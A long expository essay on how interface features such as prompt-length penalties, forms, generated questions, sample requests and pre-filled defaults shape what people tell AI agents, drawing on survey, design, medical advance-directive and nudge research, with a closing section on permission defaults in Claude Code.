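Some interfaces push people to write more without telling them what to add. Joshi and Vogel, in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, asked 29 people to write prompts for short stories, each based on three given nouns. Everyone tried three versions of the interface. The first let them send the prompt immediately. For prompts shorter than 150 words, the second made them hold down the send button for up to a minute, and the third made them move a slider up and down as many as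 225 times. Both requirements shrank as the prompt got longer, so a 15-word prompt took 203 slider movements and a 125-word prompt took 38.

People wrote longer prompts with the penalties. The median length grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. The median score for psychological ownership, the feeling that the story was theirs, also rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 with the button and 48 with the slider. People found both versions more frustrating than the ordinary one. The ordinary version always came first, so practice or growing interest in the task could explain some of the increase in length and ownership.

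Nobody rated the stories, so we don't know whether the longer prompts were better. The stories did resemble the prompts more closely, but we would expect that when users supply more of the plot. Users' feeling of ownership also seems more closely related to effort than to length. It had a correlation of 0.50 with mental demand and 0.28 with word count. One participant said moving the slider created a slightly deeper connection to the story because it felt like work.

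In a second experiment with 30 new participants, the software also showed questions suggesting details to add whenever people paused, such as how two characters had become friends. The median prompt grew to 155 words with the button and 150.5 with the slider. The penalty disappeared at almost exactly that length, so many people were probably writing until the meter was full. They wrote about a hundred extra words but did not feel reliably more ownership than people in the first experiment.

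A longer prompt can easily leave out what an agent needs. The mother could reach 150 words by describing how much her children loved the beach last year, without mentioning her father and the stairs. The extra text could also obscure the requirements that matter to her. A target number of requirements, such as the nine additional objectives that Bond and colleagues asked students for, is harder to meet with padding than a target word count.

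### Fixed forms and questions written for the task

A fixed form is predictable and cheap to run, but its designers have to decide in advance what everyone needs to say. They can get this wrong, as with bug-report forms that ask for details coding agents don't seem to need. Alternatively, a language model can read the user's request and write questions or controls to fit it.

*Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (Drosos, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 16 people who used a chatbot to understand things like a spreadsheet formula, a text about climate change and how to check whether two sets of data are correlated. One version of the chatbot had a fixed panel of options that could apply to any explanation. The other generated options from the request. For the spreadsheet formula, this second version offered choices about the level of detail, which parts to focus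 on and what the user wanted to learn.

Most people preferred the generated options. They rated them more effective for controlling the answer (6.4 on a seven-point scale, versus 5.8 for the fixed panel) but slightly more demanding. Their ratings of how much the options helped them understand the material did not reliably differ. The fixed panel seems to have done better for explaining Python code, the only task where the ratings differed reliably.

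All of these results are opinions, and the scaffold experiment shows how much opinions can differ from performance. Kewenig and colleagues, whose team included two of the researchers behind the 16-person study, left out a fixed form partly because they considered the value of generated options already established. That seems premature, because although their scaffold improved the briefs, a fixed list of questions about the reader, the message and the scope might have done nearly as well.

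*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds controls from the user's own words. If a prompt asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs, the software can turn "funny" into a slider and the number of paragraphs into a counter. In a study, 12 participants reached a target style more precisely with these controls than by typing alone.

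This technique helps people adjust preferences they have already expressed. It is less useful for finding missing ones, because the software can't make a slider for something the user never mentioned. A separate button adds suggested preferences to the prompt, but in the researchers' example, the button adds "funny" and the user just accepts it.

An agent can also ask the user directly. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reported influential early experiments with this method, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviewed people for a few minutes on subjects such as which articles they would want to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Depending on the version, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for them to judge. It then used their answers to predict their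 decisions in new cases.

The predictions were often more accurate than those based on instructions that people had written without help. People also reported that the interviews took less effort than writing a prompt and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The comparison is a good one because it measures the instructions against the person's own decisions rather than a researcher's list of what a good prompt contains. Its weakness is that the interview could influence those decisions. Someone who has just answered a question about whether the thief's family is starving may give hunger more weight in the next case, and so become easier to predict.

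The following year, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues trained a model on its own most useful questions (*STaR-GATE*, 2024). After two rounds of training, its responses beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. However, another model simulated the users and had a complete set of preferences to report, whereas real users may not know how much they value something like a sea view until somebody asks.

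Agents now routinely ask questions, but in tests by Li, Cao and colleagues, most of those questions were not about anything the user had left out. Agents can also make poor use of the answers they get. In Ghosh's trials, Grok several times asked relevant questions but then gave final responses that drifted from the task. Grok averaged 5.50 after asking questions and 7.38 with the checklist prompts, while Claude did about equally well with both.

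The checklist had an advantage in those trials because its version of the holiday prompt supplied about seven requirements at once, while the model could ask only three questions. Real users don't have those seven requirements written down for them. If they don't know what to include, three good questions could be more useful than a checklist that says "context".

### What happens to matters without a slot

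Suppose the younger child has a severe nut allergy. The mother fills in the same three slots, for budget, dates and hotel class, and the agent finds a four-star hotel within the budget where dinner is a buffet. The booking summary shows the price, dates and star rating, which all match what she entered, so she approves it.

An experiment that predates AI agents suggests that people are bad at noticing this kind of gap. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave students a fault tree, a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had a branch for each kind of problem, such as the battery, the fuel system or the ignition, and a final branch for "all other problems". The students estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

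Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". The researchers then removed three branches, to which these students had assigned another 39%, and showed the shorter diagram to a different group. To account for the missing causes, the second group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. They attributed most of the missing failures to the causes still listed, such as batteries and fuel systems. Even experienced mechanics underestimated what was missing.

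Adding a box labelled "Anything else?" may not be enough to fix an incomplete form. The students had such a box throughout, and it recovered only about 6 of the 39 missing percentage points. Something similar may have happened in the web page study, where every question came with space for free text but one participant still said that the limits of the design "are framed by the questions".

The comparison has limits. The students were estimating how often cars break down, and many of them probably had little reason to think about ignition systems. A mother whose child has a severe allergy thinks about it at every meal, so she is much less likely to overlook it than a student is to overlook the ignition. The fault-tree figures don't measure how much less likely.

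She could also leave the allergy out even if she remembers it. She might assume that the hotel will ask about it later, since a travel company that needed to know would presumably have included a slot. Or she might want to mention it and find nowhere to do so. An "Anything else?" box solves the last problem and might help with her assumption about the hotel, but it does little for a person who isn't thinking about allergies at that moment.

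A direct question would help in all of these cases. If the form included a question about whether anyone in the group had an allergy, a medical condition or difficulty walking, the mother would probably mention both the nuts and her father's trouble with stairs. Most families could answer in a few seconds. But the designer has to think of each question in advance, and no designer will think of everything, such as a family travelling with a cello.

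Adding more slots also has side effects. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the diagram into two made that kind of problem seem more important. A travel form with separate slots for hotel class, sea view, balcony and pool might similarly lead people to spend more of their budget on the hotel, although the experiment didn't test anything like that.

Letting people write freely before they see any slots should avoid some of these problems. The web-page tool and the scaffold both started with a short description or request in the user's own words, and Bond and colleagues also advise making one's own list first. An agent that had read the mother's original message would know that children were coming and could ask what they can eat.

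The agent might still not ask about dietary needs. If it is limited to four questions at a time, as Claude is, it could easily use them all on the airport, the dates, the price and the number of rooms. Designers could reduce this risk by having the agent list its assumptions before it books anything, including those about topics that never came up. A line such as "Meals: no dietary needs" would give the mother something to correct.

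## Do examples help people say what they want, or do people copy them?

Suppose the maker of the travel agent goes back from the form to an empty box and prints a sample request above it: "A week in Crete in June for two adults and two children, in a four-star hotel with a pool, for under 3,000 euros." The mother can see from this that the agent needs details of who is travelling and what they can spend, but she may also start wanting a pool because the example mentions one.

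Experiments have found that examples show people what kind of answer to give, but also draw their attention to whatever the examples mention. Whether an example helps seems to depend mostly on whether it mentions something people would have thought of anyway. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, design tasks and other kinds of writing, because there is very little research on examples in agent interfaces.

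### What examples do in surveys

During the 2000 US census, some randomly chosen households received a 1990-style form that gave examples of Hispanic nationalities, such as Colombian and Salvadoran. Others received the new form, which left the examples out. Martin compared the two groups' answers in *The Effects of Questionnaire Design on Reporting of Detailed Hispanic Groups*. People whose form had examples were more likely to name a specific nationality instead of writing something general like "Latino". The forms differed in other ways too, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

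The census examples showed people how much detail to give. A sample request can do the same for the mother. She wrote that the holiday shouldn't be too expensive because no one had told her that the agent could use a budget figure.

Examples can also remind people of things they would have left out. In *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014) asked people how much they ate of foods such as dairy, poultry and vegetables. People who saw examples reported more servings than people who saw none. Unusual examples changed the answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical foods anyway. In another experiment, people who answered in their own words left out foods that others reported when they were given a full list. They were less likely to leave out a food that the question gave as an example.

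But in some surveys, examples changed which things people mentioned, not how many. *I Say, They Say* (Aizpurua, Park and colleagues, 2021) tested examples in a question about multitasking, in a telephone survey of 1,761 Americans. One group heard "watching TV or watching kids" as examples of what else they might be doing during the call, another heard "walking or talking with someone else", and a third heard no examples. All three groups reported about the same number of activities, but people were more likely to report an activity if the interviewer had mentioned it.

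Survey researchers use the term "focusing hypothesis" for the idea that examples bias people towards reporting those examples. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* (Tourangeau, Sun and colleagues, 2016) tested it with questions about ethnicity and wine. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald, 2022) reviews these experiments and earlier ones, and concludes that people are generally more likely to give an answer if they have seen it as an example.

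Their own experiment is an exception. They asked 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia how much confidence they had in social media. For about half of them, the question included the examples "like Facebook and Twitter". Everyone then marked which of 15 listed platforms they had been thinking of. Both groups marked between four and five on average, and nearly eight in ten people marked Facebook whether or not the question had named it. People who saw the examples were less likely to mark Snapchat (30.5% against 37.3%) and "other" (19.3% against 26.0%), so the examples may have slightly narrowed what people thought of. But with 15 comparisons, two such differences could easily be due to chance.

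The examples did lower confidence in social media. Of the people who saw them, 14.3% had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence, compared with 21.0% of the others. The effect was small, came mostly from Slovenia, and didn't appear among people with a university-level education. Still, it suggests that an example can shift an opinion without changing what people say they had in mind. A sample request for somewhere "away from the crowds" could lower the mother's opinion of big resorts, even if she never mentions crowds.

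### When an example raises recall and when it lowers it

*Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* predicts that examples help people remember more when the examples point to kinds of events that don't come to mind easily, but may make people remember less when they point to kinds that do. This prediction fits most of the earlier results. The paper's field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, was generally consistent with both parts of the prediction.

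The harmful half of the prediction is part-list cueing again, and it fits Bond and colleagues' experiment, where sample objectives didn't improve coverage. The prediction also fits the food survey and explains why naming Facebook didn't remind anyone of it.

An example in instructions should therefore mention the kind of requirement that people have but tend not to think of while writing. The Crete request doesn't do this well, because most parents planning a summer holiday will think of the pool, the hotel and the price on their own. A request such as "A long weekend in Vienna with my sister, who uses a wheelchair" would do better. The mother doesn't need a wheelchair-accessible room, but the example brings up how people get around, which could remind her of her father's trouble with stairs.

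The rule is hard to follow because what comes to mind easily differs from person to person. An example about food would not help the mother much, since she is unlikely to forget her younger child's nut allergy, but another family might badly need it. A travel company could get a rough idea of what its customers forget from the changes they ask for after booking, but it would still be choosing examples for an average customer.

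Memory experiments also apply here only to a limited extent. An example that reminds someone of the yoghurt they ate on Tuesday makes their answer more accurate. But if the mother reads about a sea view and adds one to her request, she may be constructing a preference rather than remembering one, and nobody can be sure that the addition improves the request.

### Copying the sample

Design researchers have studied copying for decades as design fixation, which means sticking to the features of an example when trying to come up with something new. In David Jansson and Steven Smith's 1991 experiments, half the participants saw a picture of a sample design before they started, and the other half got only the problem description. According to the summary in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, the main finding was that features of the sample turned up unusually often in the designs of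 people who had seen it, and this held for four different design problems. These participants also copied the sample's flaws.

People can copy an example without noticing, and even while trying not to. So a line under the sample request saying "this is only an example" might not help much.

Examples can also help designers. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples came up with more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories but were more novel. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, suggest that some kinds of example restrict people's thinking while others stimulate it.

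For someone designing a chair, a few original ideas may well be more useful than a wide range of ordinary ones. Someone instructing an agent usually needs the range more. The mother has no use for a novel requirement, but she does need to cover several unrelated subjects, such as money, stairs and nuts, so the finding of fewer categories matters more in her case.

Older AI research offers clear evidence that people copy written examples. Before language models could write their own test questions, researchers paid crowdworkers to write them, and the workers' instructions usually included a few samples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 sets of these questions. It identified the most common word pattern in each set's samples, such as "how long did", and searched for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the samples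 and about 60% of the workers' questions.

In one set, about how long events last, all three samples began with "how long", and so did 88% of the questions that researchers later used for testing. But "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so people might have used it anyway. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples.

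| | With sample questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Duration task: questions using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Duration task: different patterns used | 4 | 10 |
| Reference task: questions using "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Reference task: different patterns used | 5 | 9 |

The reference task involved working out whom or what a text refers to. The students would have used "how long" quite often anyway, but the samples made them use it much more and roughly halved the variety of what they wrote. Ten students is a small group, though the result agrees with the pattern in the 14 large collections.

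Crowdworkers have good reasons to copy. They are writing for somebody else, they have no preferences of their own about the questions, and a question that looks like the sample is unlikely to be rejected. The mother would probably copy less, because the holiday affects her directly and she has more of her own to say about it.

### What people take from sample prompts and files

People stay close to the examples that AI tools give them. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two tools that let non-experts explore how a language model works. Both offer example prompts and let people type their own. With the older tool, Transformer Explainer, 14 of 29 people extended one of the examples, and 12 of those 14 used the tool's default sentence. Of the 27 prompts they made this way, 26 just added words to the end.

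People using PatchLens also kept their own prompts close to the examples, typically differing from the nearest one by three tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with one token for Transformer Explainer. Twelve of the 32 people tried factual sentences modelled on the tutorial's landmark examples, such as one about the capital of Australia.

When Transformer Explainer's users built on an example, it was nearly always the default sentence, although several others were on offer. This shows how much can depend on which example comes first. Their edits are weak evidence about what people want, because changing one word at a time is a sensible way to find out how a model behaves.

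People can copy the wording of a task as well as official examples. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, frequent search engine users wrote prompts that stuck more closely to the wording of their assigned task, while frequent ChatGPT users seemed readier to move away from it. Practice with ChatGPT may therefore reduce copying, although people who use it a lot could differ from the others in many other ways.

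Prompt galleries offer examples on a much larger scale. On these websites, users of image generators can browse pictures alongside the prompts that produced them and reuse the prompts they like. Gallery prompts are full of stock phrases, such as "4k" and the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski. Partly for this reason, Adamkiewicz, Romanowski and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 12.3 million new prompts for *PromptMap*, which they arranged on a map so that similar pictures sat close together.

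They then asked 60 people to make a desktop wallpaper and a birthday card. Twenty had the map, 20 could search a collection of prompts written by other users, and 20 had no examples. The three groups gave similar ratings for how good their pictures looked, how well the pictures matched what they had in mind and how satisfied they were. On average, people took about seven minutes without examples, nine with the search and ten with the map, though times varied a lot within each group.

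With 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate benefit. In a separate study with 12 people, the examples did change how they worked. They tended to adapt an example instead of writing a prompt, looking at the result and trying again.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because people can get their vision from the gallery itself. Someone who opens it with no particular picture in mind, sees a picture of a garden party and generates something similar can truthfully report that the result matches their vision.

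### Copying into the files that agents read

The closest evidence on agents comes from programmers' context files. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) studied the rules that developers wrote for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, in 401 popular open-source projects, and found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates. A few projects with very long files count heavily in that figure. With complete copies excluded, the average project had 16.3% duplicated lines, but the share was over 96% in the ten projects with the most copying.

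Developers took these lines from sources including similar projects, the documentation of software they were using and public collections of ready-made rules. The share of duplicates was higher for instructions about how the AI should behave than for descriptions of the project. Jiang and Nam suggest that such instructions may transfer more easily between projects, or that developers reuse them because this kind of writing is still new to them. If the second explanation is right, people copy most where they are least sure what to write and least able to judge whether a copied line is good.

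Copying is sometimes reasonable. One project copied the line "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the makers of that software, who presumably know which version people should use. Other common lines do little harm or good. For example, several projects include "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication", which a capable agent would probably do unprompted. By Kearns's test, most such lines don't belong in the file.

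The duplicate count is only a rough measure of copying. It misses lines that a developer copied and then reworded, and it includes any stock phrases that two people wrote independently. It also can't show whether the examples helped, because that depends on what the developers would have written without the templates.

Copied lines may stay in place for a long time. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 files in Cursor's older format and found that 67.3% had never changed after their creation. Most of these came from small projects with a single contributor. Some of the projects had probably stopped developing altogether, so their unchanged files are little evidence of how people treat rules they still use. The more popular projects in Jiang and Nam's study updated their rules more often. Of the 374 that kept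 them in the standard folder, 281 had changed something in it at least once. So it is mainly people working alone on small projects who tend to keep their first version, and they are also the most like an ordinary user who wants to book a holiday.

No study seems to have given people different sample requests for an agent, or different sample context files, and compared what they then asked for. Such a study would be cheap to run. Researchers could show half of the participants the Crete request and the other half the Vienna one, then count how many people in each group mentioned pools or stairs in their own requests.

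### How many examples, which ones and when

Until somebody runs it, advice about examples in agent interfaces has to rest on the neighbouring research.

A single example is risky because people can't tell which parts of it they are free to change. Two or three different examples would make this clearer, but adding more of the same kind doesn't seem to help. One question set that Parmar and colleagues examined came with 18 examples, far more than most, and 13 of them shared a pattern. In the training data, 85% of the workers' questions followed that pattern.

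The examples should therefore differ in substance. From three requests for beach hotels at different prices, the mother would learn to state a price and not much else. A request that mentions a wheelchair, one that mentions a dog and one that mentions a night shift the day before would cover more ground, and each includes something people could easily forget. This idea has some support. University applicants in Germany reported more symptoms, sources of information and worries about college when the questions came with a wide range of examples, according to the review by Aizpurua and colleagues.

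Parmar and colleagues also recommend showing each person a different random selection of examples from a large and varied pool. Individual users might copy just as much as before, but they wouldn't all copy the same thing. If a travel company did this, a few customers would pick up the idea of a sea view, rather than thousands. The company would also find it harder to use its examples to sell sea views.

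Deciding when to show an example is harder, because examples both show people what kind of answer to give and remind them of things to include. People need to know the kind of answer before they write, but reminders are safer afterwards, in line with Bond and colleagues' advice about ready-made lists.

Before the mother starts writing, an interface could show her a sample request from an unrelated task, such as hiring a van to move house, with a date, a price limit and a note about a narrow street. This would show her how specific to be without suggesting anything about hotels. Placeholders like the ones in GitHub's menu do something similar, since {budget} shows that a figure is needed without proposing one. After she has written her request, and before the agent books anything, the interface could show her a few things that other travellers forgot to mention. If one of them is about stairs,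 she will probably recognise at once that it applies to her.

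## How far do pre-filled answers decide what people specify?

Suppose the travel form opens with "four stars" already selected. The mother could easily change it, but she has no firm view on hotel class and may well leave it. If the form opened with "two adults, no children", she would correct it at once. Research on defaults is broadly consistent with this example. A pre-filled answer can change what a substantial minority of people specify, probably because many of them had no settled view.

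The closest tested parallel to standing instructions for an agent is the advance directive, a document in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become too ill to say so. Like a context file, it covers situations the writer can only partly foresee, and someone else acts on it when the writer may not be there to explain.

### Ticked boxes on a form for future doctors

For *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) recruited 132 outpatients at a Philadelphia hospital. All were at least 50, had incurable chest diseases such as lung cancer, and had no advance directive yet. The directives they completed in the study were real legal documents.

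Each patient received one of three forms at random, all offering the same choices. Patients picked an overall goal, which could be extending life or minimising pain and suffering, and said whether they would want each of five life-sustaining treatments, such as a feeding tube. One form came with Xs already beside minimising pain and suffering and beside refusing the treatments. Another came with Xs beside extending life and accepting the treatments. The third had no marks. Patients could cross out any X they disagreed with and initial a different line.

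Among patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when the form preselected it, 61% when the form preselected nothing, and 43% when the form preselected life extension. Choices about particular treatments shifted too. For example, 54% declined a feeding tube on the comfort form, compared with 26% on the life-extension form.

The gap between the two marked forms is 34 percentage points. If no patient rejected a goal because the form had marked it, about a third of patients went along with whichever goal was marked, and the rest would have chosen the same goal on either form. One patient rewrote the whole document, and the researchers had to exclude him because his answers no longer fitted their categories.

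These percentages leave out the patients who never returned a usable form, more than a quarter of the total. That could distort the comparison if people who disliked the preselected answer were less likely to return one. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. In that analysis, 50% of the comfort group, 47% of the unmarked group and 31% of the life-extension group chose comfort.

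The differences shrink because this analysis counts everyone who didn't return the form as not having chosen comfort. Halpern and colleagues consider that assumption implausible, since many of those patients may have wanted comfort without finishing the paperwork, so they treated the analysis as secondary. But it does expose a weakness in the comparison between the comfort form and the unmarked one. The percentages imply that 20 patients chose comfort on each, so the comfort-form group looks more inclined towards comfort mainly because fewer of its members returned the form (26 of 40, against 33 of 43). The trial is therefore good evidence that the two marked forms produced different choices, but much weaker evidence that marking comfort leads more people to choose it than marking nothing.

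The order of the answers may also have affected people's choices. The preselected answer always came first, and the unmarked form listed comfort first. The life-extension form therefore differed from the other two in the order of its answers as well as in its preselected answer.

After the forms came back, a researcher phoned the patients, explained the experiment and how the other forms differed, read their choices back to them and asked if they wanted to change anything. Two of the 95 patients decided to reconsider, but neither changed a choice about care. One sent in a new form that only named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent one. Patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning two months later.

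Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about such care, which would make these constructed preferences. The phone calls fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because a new directive presumably needed fresh signatures from two witnesses or a notary, and people tend to stand by what they have already signed. The patients' later agreement also doesn't settle whether anyone was entitled to mark the box for them.

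### The larger trial, and what happened to the patients

Halpern and a larger team repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania and followed them for a median of 18 months. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports smaller differences in the same direction.

| Patients choosing comfort | Comfort preselected | Nothing preselected | Life extension preselected |
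|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, those who returned the form | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| 2013, everyone assigned a form | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| 2020, those who returned the form | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| 2020, everyone in the main analysis | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The figures in the last row are so low because only 54% of the patients in the main analysis returned a valid form. The gap between the two marked forms was 26 points among patients who returned a valid form and 12 points among all patients in the analysis.

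The default also seems to work when patients have different initial preferences. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports on Chinese patients with advanced cancer, who were much less inclined towards comfort care than the Americans. Preselecting comfort care raised the share who chose it from 16.3% to 32.6%, and preselecting life extension raised the share who chose that from 37.2% to 66%.

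In the 2020 trial, however, the patients' care hardly differed. The researchers mainly wanted to check that marking a box wouldn't reduce the time patients spent out of hospital, and it didn't. The groups were also similar in quality of life, place of death, admissions to hospital and intensive care, and the cost of inpatient care.

Several things could explain this. Nearly half the patients had no valid directive from the trial, so any effect of the 12-point difference in stated goals would have been harder to detect in the care of the whole group. Some patients probably never reached the point where their directive mattered. Doctors and relatives also don't simply follow what a form says.

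In an experiment by Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues, 1,706 people imagined being a patient or the patient's spouse. Patients were more likely to ask for comfort care when the advance directive form had preselected it. The pairs then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. Patients and spouses were more likely to override the directive if it came from the form with defaults, apparently because they had less confidence in it. The default no longer affected the final decision. These scenarios were hypothetical, so real families may behave differently.

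An agent offers less of this protection. A spouse who knows that a box came already ticked can discount it, but an agent that receives "four stars" usually can't tell whether the mother chose it or left it alone. Software also enforces permission settings exactly as they stand. A default that changed what patients wrote without changing their care could therefore have more practical effect in an agent's settings. A designer could restore some of the protection by telling the agent which answers the user actively picked, so that it would give up the four stars before giving up the ground-floor room she chose.

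### Why people keep a pre-filled answer

Researchers usually give three explanations, and all of them could apply to the mother's four stars.

The simplest explanation is that keeping the answer takes no work, while changing it means at least looking at the alternatives. The second is that people read a default as a recommendation. She may assume that the travel company preselected four stars because families like hers are usually happy with them. The third is that the default becomes her reference point. Once she thinks of the holiday as a four-star one, choosing three stars feels like giving something up, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If the form had started at three stars, the fourth would have looked like an optional expense.

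*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from experiments with about 74,000 people to find out which explanation matters most. Two trained assistants rated how strongly each explanation was likely to apply in each study. Defaults had larger effects where the assistants thought people would see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. The ratings for effort had no measurable relationship with the size of the effect.

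Effort may still matter. Nearly all of these experiments made it easy to switch, so effort varied little among them. It varies much more outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, then began to require a notarised statement. Agent products differ less dramatically, but some settings are one keystroke away and others are in a menu that only an administrator can open. The ratings are also rough, because the assistants used descriptions of the studies to judge what participants had probably thought.

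The explanations lead to different predictions about who will change a setting. If people keep a default because they take it as advice, they should be more willing to drop it when they distrust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment that found this. For example, a traveller who suspects the company earns more from four-star hotels would look at the other options.

Pre-filled answers have less effect on people with strong preferences, whatever the reason the effect occurs. Halpern and colleagues point out that when Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, introduced drug coverage with a standard deductible of $250, most people chose plans with no deductible.

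### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. That is close to the 26 points in the larger patient trial, and both figures measure the gap between setting the default to one option and setting it to the other. The results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two went in the opposite direction.

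Some researchers doubt averages like this because of publication bias: journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, so the average of the published ones can be too high. In nudge research, the argument started when Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges in *The effectiveness of nudging*. They reported an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was higher, at 0.62. They found signs of publication bias, but judged it moderate and kept their main conclusion that nudges work.

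In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several ways of correcting for missing studies, and the average effect fell to 0.04. The results were less uniform than the title suggests. For nudges that provide information and those that help people carry out their intentions, such as reminders, the evidence favoured an average effect of zero. For nudges that change how options are arranged, which include defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, that average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

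Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found average effects near zero in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but named defaults as an exception. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose check for missing studies suggested that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The evidence for defaults is therefore stronger than for other nudges, though the estimate of 0.68 may still be too high.

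Later work has mostly confirmed that the average nudge does little. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which covered incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises another study, which pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudging. After correction, that study found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. It also found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work, partly because most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality.

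Researchers could get the full record of trials by government "nudge units", so these trials avoid the problem of missing studies. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos in which nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the units' own trials. However, the units had tested hardly any defaults, and the comparison excluded the few they had. The result is a good reason to expect little from a reworded reminder, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a pre-ticked box.

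The most recent challenge, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), instead questions the near-zero corrected averages. It points out that they are near zero partly because the statistical models assume a symmetrical spread of effects. Since few published nudges backfired, the models imply that many such results exist but went unpublished. The same data are also consistent with most nudges doing almost nothing, a few working well and hardly any backfiring. For effects in the intended direction, the models' average is 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the method.

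The objection to the near-zero average is sound, but the replacement figures average only the effects above zero. Such an average is always positive, even if effects fall evenly on both sides of zero. The figures show that some nudges work, which Maier and colleagues also accept, but a designer can't use them to predict whether the next nudge will work.

Newer evidence on defaults is mixed. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises research on reducing meat consumption that recommends making the meat-free meal the default in public canteens. By contrast, *Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges* reviews attempts to curb unnecessary treatment by changing what doctors' software preselects, and finds inconsistent effects. A default of ten opioid tablets per prescription may have reduced the use of large packs by 14 points, but an increase of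 23 points was also possible. Doctors prescribe every day and may have firmer habits than patients filling in their first advance directive.

The 2020 patient trial is probably a better guide than any of the averages. It was large, and since its main question was about time in hospital, the researchers would probably have published it whichever options the patients ticked.

### Defaults in agent products

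The best data on how often people change an agent's settings are about permission to act. Until this year, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) tracked how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose as they gained experience.

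Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust, and partly to users adjusting the product to suit their existing preference for independence. If so, the default mainly delayed a choice that many people would have made anyway. But the experienced users are the ones who stayed, so they don't include anyone who hated approving every command and gave up in the first week, much as patients who disliked their form may have dropped out of the 2013 results. The other 80% of new users' sessions also don't measure how many people left the default alone, since a user can approve some kinds of action automatically and check the rest.

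Anthropic has since reversed the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode, where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another route when an action is blocked. In October, Anthropic said it was extending the change to most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement adds that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in Anthropic's tests. That may be a good reason to keep the default, and it also makes the default's implied recommendation explicit.

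The reversal resembles swapping the X on the patients' form. The share of people who switch back to manual approval would help measure the default's power, but no such figure seems to be public. It would also need careful interpretation, because the old way of running without approval had no automated check, so people now have a safer option as well as a different default. Randomly assigning new users to start in one mode or the other would measure the default's effect more clearly.

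The new default will probably last longer than the old one. A default that asks for approval interrupts people dozens of times a day, and every interruption reminds them that they could turn it off. Without those reminders, people would have to think of the setting themselves, most likely after something had gone wrong.

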